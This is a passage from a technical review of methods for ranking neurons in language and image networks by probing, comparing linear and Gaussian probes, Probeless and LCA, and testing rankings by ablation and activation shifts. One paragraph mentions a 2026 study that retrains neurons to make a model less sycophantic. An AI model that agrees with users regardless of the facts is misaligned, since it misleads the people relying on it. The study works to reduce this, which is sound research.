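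The Gaussian probe is non-linear because it fits separate variances for each label. Suppose a neuron's average activation is zero for both nouns and verbs, but its standard deviation is 1 for nouns and 3 for verbs. If nouns and verbs are equally common, the Gaussian probe predicts "noun" when the activation is between −1.57 and 1.57 and "verb" otherwise, which is right about 74% of the time. Logistic regression on this neuron alone gives it a weight of zero, because the averages are equal. A neuron can therefore rank high with the Gaussian probe and last with a linear one.

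The greedy search can also miss neurons that are useful only together. If a property is the exclusive-or of two neurons, neither neuron helps on its own, so the search may not add either one, even though the Gaussian probe could use the pair.

### When the activations are not Gaussian

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that real activations often have other distributions. In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters in multilingual BERT. They tested 29 combinations of language and grammatical property, using 100 random subsets of neurons at each size below 768. Their linear probe came from LCA and was trained on all the neurons, then tested with those outside the subset set to zero.

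The table gives accuracy in percent and the estimated share of the uncertainty about the label that the neurons remove. A share of 1 would mean perfect prediction. A negative share means the probe's probabilities are worse than using each label's overall frequency.

| Neurons | Linear accuracy | Gaussian accuracy | Linear share | Gaussian share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51 | 69 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
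| 50 | 59 | 80 | −0.18 | −1.20 |
| 100 | 65 | 84 | −0.06 | −3.97 |
| 250 | 77 | 88 | 0.24 | −61.70 |
| 500 | 88 | 88 | 0.59 | −413.80 |
| 768 | 95 | 87 | 0.78 | −1,067.08 |

The Gaussian probe is more accurate on small subsets of neurons, but its probabilities become extremely poor as more neurons are added. It still gets most labels right, but when it is wrong, it assigns far too much probability to the wrong label. Adding neurons cannot remove information, so the decline comes from the probe. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues work around this by reporting the best estimate from any smaller subset, but the faulty probabilities can still affect which neurons the search adds next.

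The linear probe scores low on small subsets for a different reason. It learned its weights with all the neurons present, as in the ablation test of LCA. Neither result separates how informative the neurons are from how well the probe handles a subset.

### Separating the probe from its ranking

Researchers usually test a ranking by giving its top neurons to the kind of probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov point out that a good probe can then hide a bad ranking. Suppose two probes each produce a ranking, and a researcher tests each probe on the top 50 neurons from each ranking. The accuracies below are made up.

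| | Probe A's ranking | Probe B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 86 | 90 |
| Probe B | 75 | 80 |

Both probes do better with B's ranking, but the usual test makes A's ranking look better because it compares probe A on its own ranking (86%) with probe B on its own ranking (80%). If probe A had scored only 78% with its own ranking, the same test would have made B look like the better probe, although A is more accurate with either ranking.

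To separate the two effects, Antverg and Belinkov tested a linear probe and a Gaussian probe with each of seven neuron rankings. These were a slightly modified version of LCA's ranking, the Gaussian probe's ranking, a new one called Probeless, the reverse of each, and a random order. They ran the tests on nine languages and layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT, which gave 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer.

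Probeless needs no training. It scores a neuron by adding up the differences between its average activations for each pair of labels:

score = Σ |average for label z − average for label z′|

For a property with two labels, the score is the difference between the two averages. If two neurons are equally informative but one has activations ten times larger, that neuron gets a score ten times higher, whereas an unpenalised probe would give it a smaller weight.

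In nearly half of the 156 cases, every ranking did better than the random order with either probe, and the random order did better than every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In many other cases, the choice of probe mattered more than the choice of neurons. For parts of speech in Hindi at layer 12, the Gaussian probe did better with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the linear probe did with its top neurons, once the sets were large enough. For Russian animacy at layer 2, the linear probe did better with random or bottom-ranked neurons than the Gaussian probe did with its top neurons.

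Antverg and Belinkov attribute the Gaussian probe's successes partly to memorisation, because its selectivity was lower than the linear probe's beyond a certain number of neurons. Memorisation helps most on part-of-speech tagging, where many common words, such as pronouns, nearly always have the same label. They attribute the probe's failures to activations that do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

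With the same probe, neither ranking was best for every number of neurons. For small sets, the linear probe was more accurate on the Gaussian ranking's top neurons than on those from its own ranking, LCA. For larger sets, LCA was better. LCA's top few neurons are therefore not always the most useful ones even for a linear probe, at least after retraining on those neurons alone.

In every case, the top 100 neurons of the three rankings had more neurons in common than the average of 1.7 for three random selections of 100 out of 768. Two random selections would share 13 on average. LCA and Probeless usually overlapped the most, even though LCA and the Gaussian method both use probes and Probeless does not.

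### How far ranking methods agree

*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi et al., 2023) compares six methods of ranking neurons on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa. Three use the weights of linear probes that differ only in their penalty, which is L1 (lasso), L2 (ridge) or both (LCA). The others are the Gaussian probe, Probeless and IoU, which measures how often a neuron's high activations coincide with the label. For each label, such as "noun", the paper compares the methods' top 10 to 50 neurons in a layer.

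In BERT, LCA and Probeless shared up to 66% of their top neurons, the most of any pair. LCA and lasso shared up to 64%, and Probeless and lasso 55%. Ridge, however, shared at most 29% with any other method, including the two other linear probes. Random selections shared less than 3% with any method.

Changing only the penalty can replace most of a linear probe's top neurons, which makes it harder to speak of "the linear probe's ranking". When Fan and colleagues trained an unpenalised linear classifier on 50 neurons from each of four methods, ridge's neurons gave the highest accuracy at 97%, against 95% for lasso's and 94% for Probeless's. Different neurons can therefore give similar accuracy in practice, as well as in a toy example.

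The Gaussian probe agreed least with the other methods. Fan and colleagues measured agreement between two methods by dividing the number of neurons on both of their lists by the number on at least one, then averaged each method's scores across the other methods.

| Method | Average overlap in BERT |
|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 |
| LCA | 0.258 |
| Lasso | 0.240 |
| Ridge | 0.177 |
| IoU | 0.156 |
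| Gaussian | 0.086 |
| Random | 0.021 |

Fan and colleagues suggest that neurons selected by several methods are more likely to be informative. This is reasonable if the methods make different errors, but half of them are linear probes, and lasso and LCA are almost the same method, so scoring by agreement favors linear rankings. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods could skew the result, and that a method which found a different set of useful neurons would score badly. The Gaussian probe's low score could mean that its ranking is poor or that it finds neurons that linear probes miss.

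The choice of input can matter as much as the choice of penalty. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) used the weights of linear probes to choose which neurons to retrain to make a language model less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with the user regardless of the facts). It trained one probe on the model's activations and another on features that a second network had extracted from them. After the second probe's weights were converted back to the model's neurons, the largest weights differed strongly from those of the first probe. However, the converted weights for layer 20 were very similar whichever other layers the probe included.

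### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have ranked a network's neurons with both a linear probe and an MLP and compared the two rankings. Durrani and colleagues mention a 2019 study that ranked neurons with random forests, which are also non-linear, but they do not compare its ranking with their own.

The comparisons between LCA and the Gaussian probe come closest to testing whether linear and non-linear probes rely on the same neurons. The Gaussian probe is non-linear, and its top neurons overlap little with those of linear probes, so this evidence does not support the idea that they do. But non-linearity may not be the cause of the difference, because the Gaussian probe also makes a strong assumption about the activations and selects neurons by a greedy search instead of by weight. Even two linear probes can share as few as 29% of their top neurons, so a low overlap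 is not surprising.

Stańczak and colleagues' method could settle the question. They train a probe on random subsets of neurons, setting the rest to zero, so that one set of weights works for many subsets. A greedy search can then score subsets without retraining the probe, which can be linear or an MLP. LCA's probe is the special case in which every training step uses all the neurons.

Stańczak and colleagues trained a linear probe and probes with one and two hidden layers on the same random subsets of neurons. Adding one hidden layer raised the share of uncertainty removed from 0.04 to 0.06 with 10 neurons, from 0.35 to 0.43 with 100, and from 0.74 to 0.80 with 500. A second hidden layer made almost no further difference. They call the advantage of non-linear probes modest. They did not compare which neurons the linear and non-linear probes would select.

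Running the same greedy search with both versions would produce two rankings that differ only in the form of the probe used. The researcher would also need to repeat the linear search from several random starts. If two linear runs shared 70% of their top neurons, the form of the probe would matter little if a linear run and an MLP run shared 65%, but a lot if they shared 20%.

### From the probe to the network

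Even if every kind of probe ranked neurons in the same order, the network might use neurons other than the highest-ranked ones. *Causal and anti-causal learning in pattern recognition for neuroimaging* (2015) gives two counterexamples from brain research that also apply to artificial networks.

In the first counterexample, one neuron drives a second neuron, which drives the output. A decoder that predicts the output from both needs only the second, so it doesn't reveal that the first neuron is also a cause. In the second counterexample, an unmeasured variable drives two neurons and the output. The decoder may need both neurons, although changing either would have no effect on the output. This could happen in a transformer when a researcher probes the representation of one word but the network gets its answer from another word's representation.

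*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) shows that non-linear decoders have the same problem. To find out whether a network uses a neuron, researchers have to change the neuron's activation inside the network and see what effect this has.

Antverg and Belinkov did this with English, Spanish and French. They first tried ablation, setting the top-ranked neurons in one layer to zero and letting multilingual BERT finish predicting the word. In most cases, they could remove about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without affecting the output. After they removed 600 to 700, the model made many errors, but mostly by predicting meaningless punctuation. In some cases, removing the lowest-ranked neurons gave better results than removing the highest-ranked ones.

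They then tried moving the activations towards another label instead. To change a word from present to past tense, they changed each selected neuron by

coefficient × (average activation for past − average activation for present)

The coefficient was 8 for the top-ranked neuron and fell to 0 for the lowest-ranked. A change counted as successful if the model predicted the same dictionary word with a different value of the property, such as "slept" instead of "sleeps". This method worked much better than setting neurons to zero. For Spanish gender at layer 2, changing the top 50 neurons in Probeless's ranking made 49% of predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions were successful changes. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero made 1% wrong and produced no successful changes.

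The table gives the percentage of successful changes, followed by the number of neurons changed, at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping much.

| Property and layer | LCA | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 2 | 39 / 60 | 26 / 150 | 38 / 30 |
| English tense, layer 7 | 37 / 50 | 34 / 70 | 34 / 30 |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51 / 60 | 41 / 120 | 46 / 30 |
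| Spanish number, layer 2 | 28 / 110 | 19 / 100 | 35 / 60 |
| Spanish number, layer 7 | 26 / 50 | 20 / 40 | 25 / 30 |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23 / 150 | 16 / 140 | 40 / 80 |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29 / 50 | 25 / 80 | 37 / 50 |
| Spanish gender, layer 7 | 29 / 50 | 31 / 50 | 33 / 30 |
| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 26 / 130 | 16 / 110 | 35 / 60 |

LCA did better than the Gaussian ranking in eight of the nine rows, although the Gaussian ranking had been better for probing with small sets of neurons. So good probing results do not guarantee that a ranking finds the neurons the model uses. Probeless had the highest success rate in five rows and LCA in four, and Probeless never needed more neurons than either of the other rankings. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless is the most effective ranking for interventions in this model. In XLM-RoBERTa, LCA and Probeless both did better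 than the Gaussian ranking.

However, this test favours Probeless. The size of each change depends on the difference between the neuron's average activations, and Probeless ranks neurons by that same difference. Its top neurons therefore receive the largest changes, which are more likely to affect the output. This could also explain part of LCA's lead over the Gaussian ranking, since LCA's top neurons overlap more with Probeless's. A fairer test would make the total change in activation equal for every ranking.

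The experiment still shows that LCA's top neurons are not arbitrary. Changing 50 or 60 of them altered the tense of more than a third of the English words without turning them into different words, while changing neurons from the bottom of the ranking had no effect. But the experiment does not show that these are the only neurons the model uses for tense, or the most important ones.

### Ablation in image networks

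Researchers have tested the same assumption in image networks, using neurons that respond mostly to one class of image. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes an experiment that found little relationship between how strongly a neuron prefers one class and how much overall accuracy drops when that neuron is removed. But a neuron that matters for one class out of many can have little effect on overall accuracy, so *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured accuracy on each class separately. Removing the five most informative neurons for a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%.

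In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared ablation with linear probes in four image networks, including AlexNet and ResNet101. For each class, they measured how much more a neuron responds to that class than to others, and how active it is on average. They divided each layer's neurons into 16 equal-sized groups by these two measures. They then trained a linear probe on each group to identify the class, and separately removed each group from the network. They measured the damage by how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranked guesses.

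The probes did best on neurons that responded either much more or much less to the class than to other images. Removing the neurons that responded much less did not affect how well the network recognised the class. Removing neurons that responded more strongly to the class did serious damage mainly when they were also highly active. In one layer of AlexNet, removing the group with the highest activity and the strongest preference for the class lowered the correct answer by nearly 300 places in the network's ranking for pictures of bookcases. For the junco, a small bird, removing a group never lowered it by more than 60 places.

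The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16. In ResNet101 and MobileNetV2, removing other groups could also do considerable damage. Hayne and colleagues conclude that linear probes are somewhat useful because the neurons they find partly overlap with those important to the network.

Some of the gap between probing and ablation may come from ablating neurons by setting them to zero. This changes a neuron's activation less if it is usually near zero than if it is usually high. A neuron that stays near zero for bookcases and is active for other images can help a probe recognise bookcases, but setting it to zero on a picture of a bookcase changes almost nothing. Raising its activation on that picture might have a larger effect. An ablation that has little effect is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the neuron, as the Spanish gender results also suggest.

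A network's weights alone do not reliably show which neurons matter to a decision either. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studied a small transformer that classifies elliptic curves, a kind of mathematical equation, by whether a quantity called the rank is 0 or 1. The study ordered 512 neurons by how well their activations separate the two classes, and again by the size of their output weights, which set how strongly each activation directly affects the output. The ten neurons with the largest output weights were all outside the top 100 for separating the classes. A neuron with a large output weight can contribute little to the decision if its activation is about the same for both classes, so a researcher has to consider the weight and the activation together.
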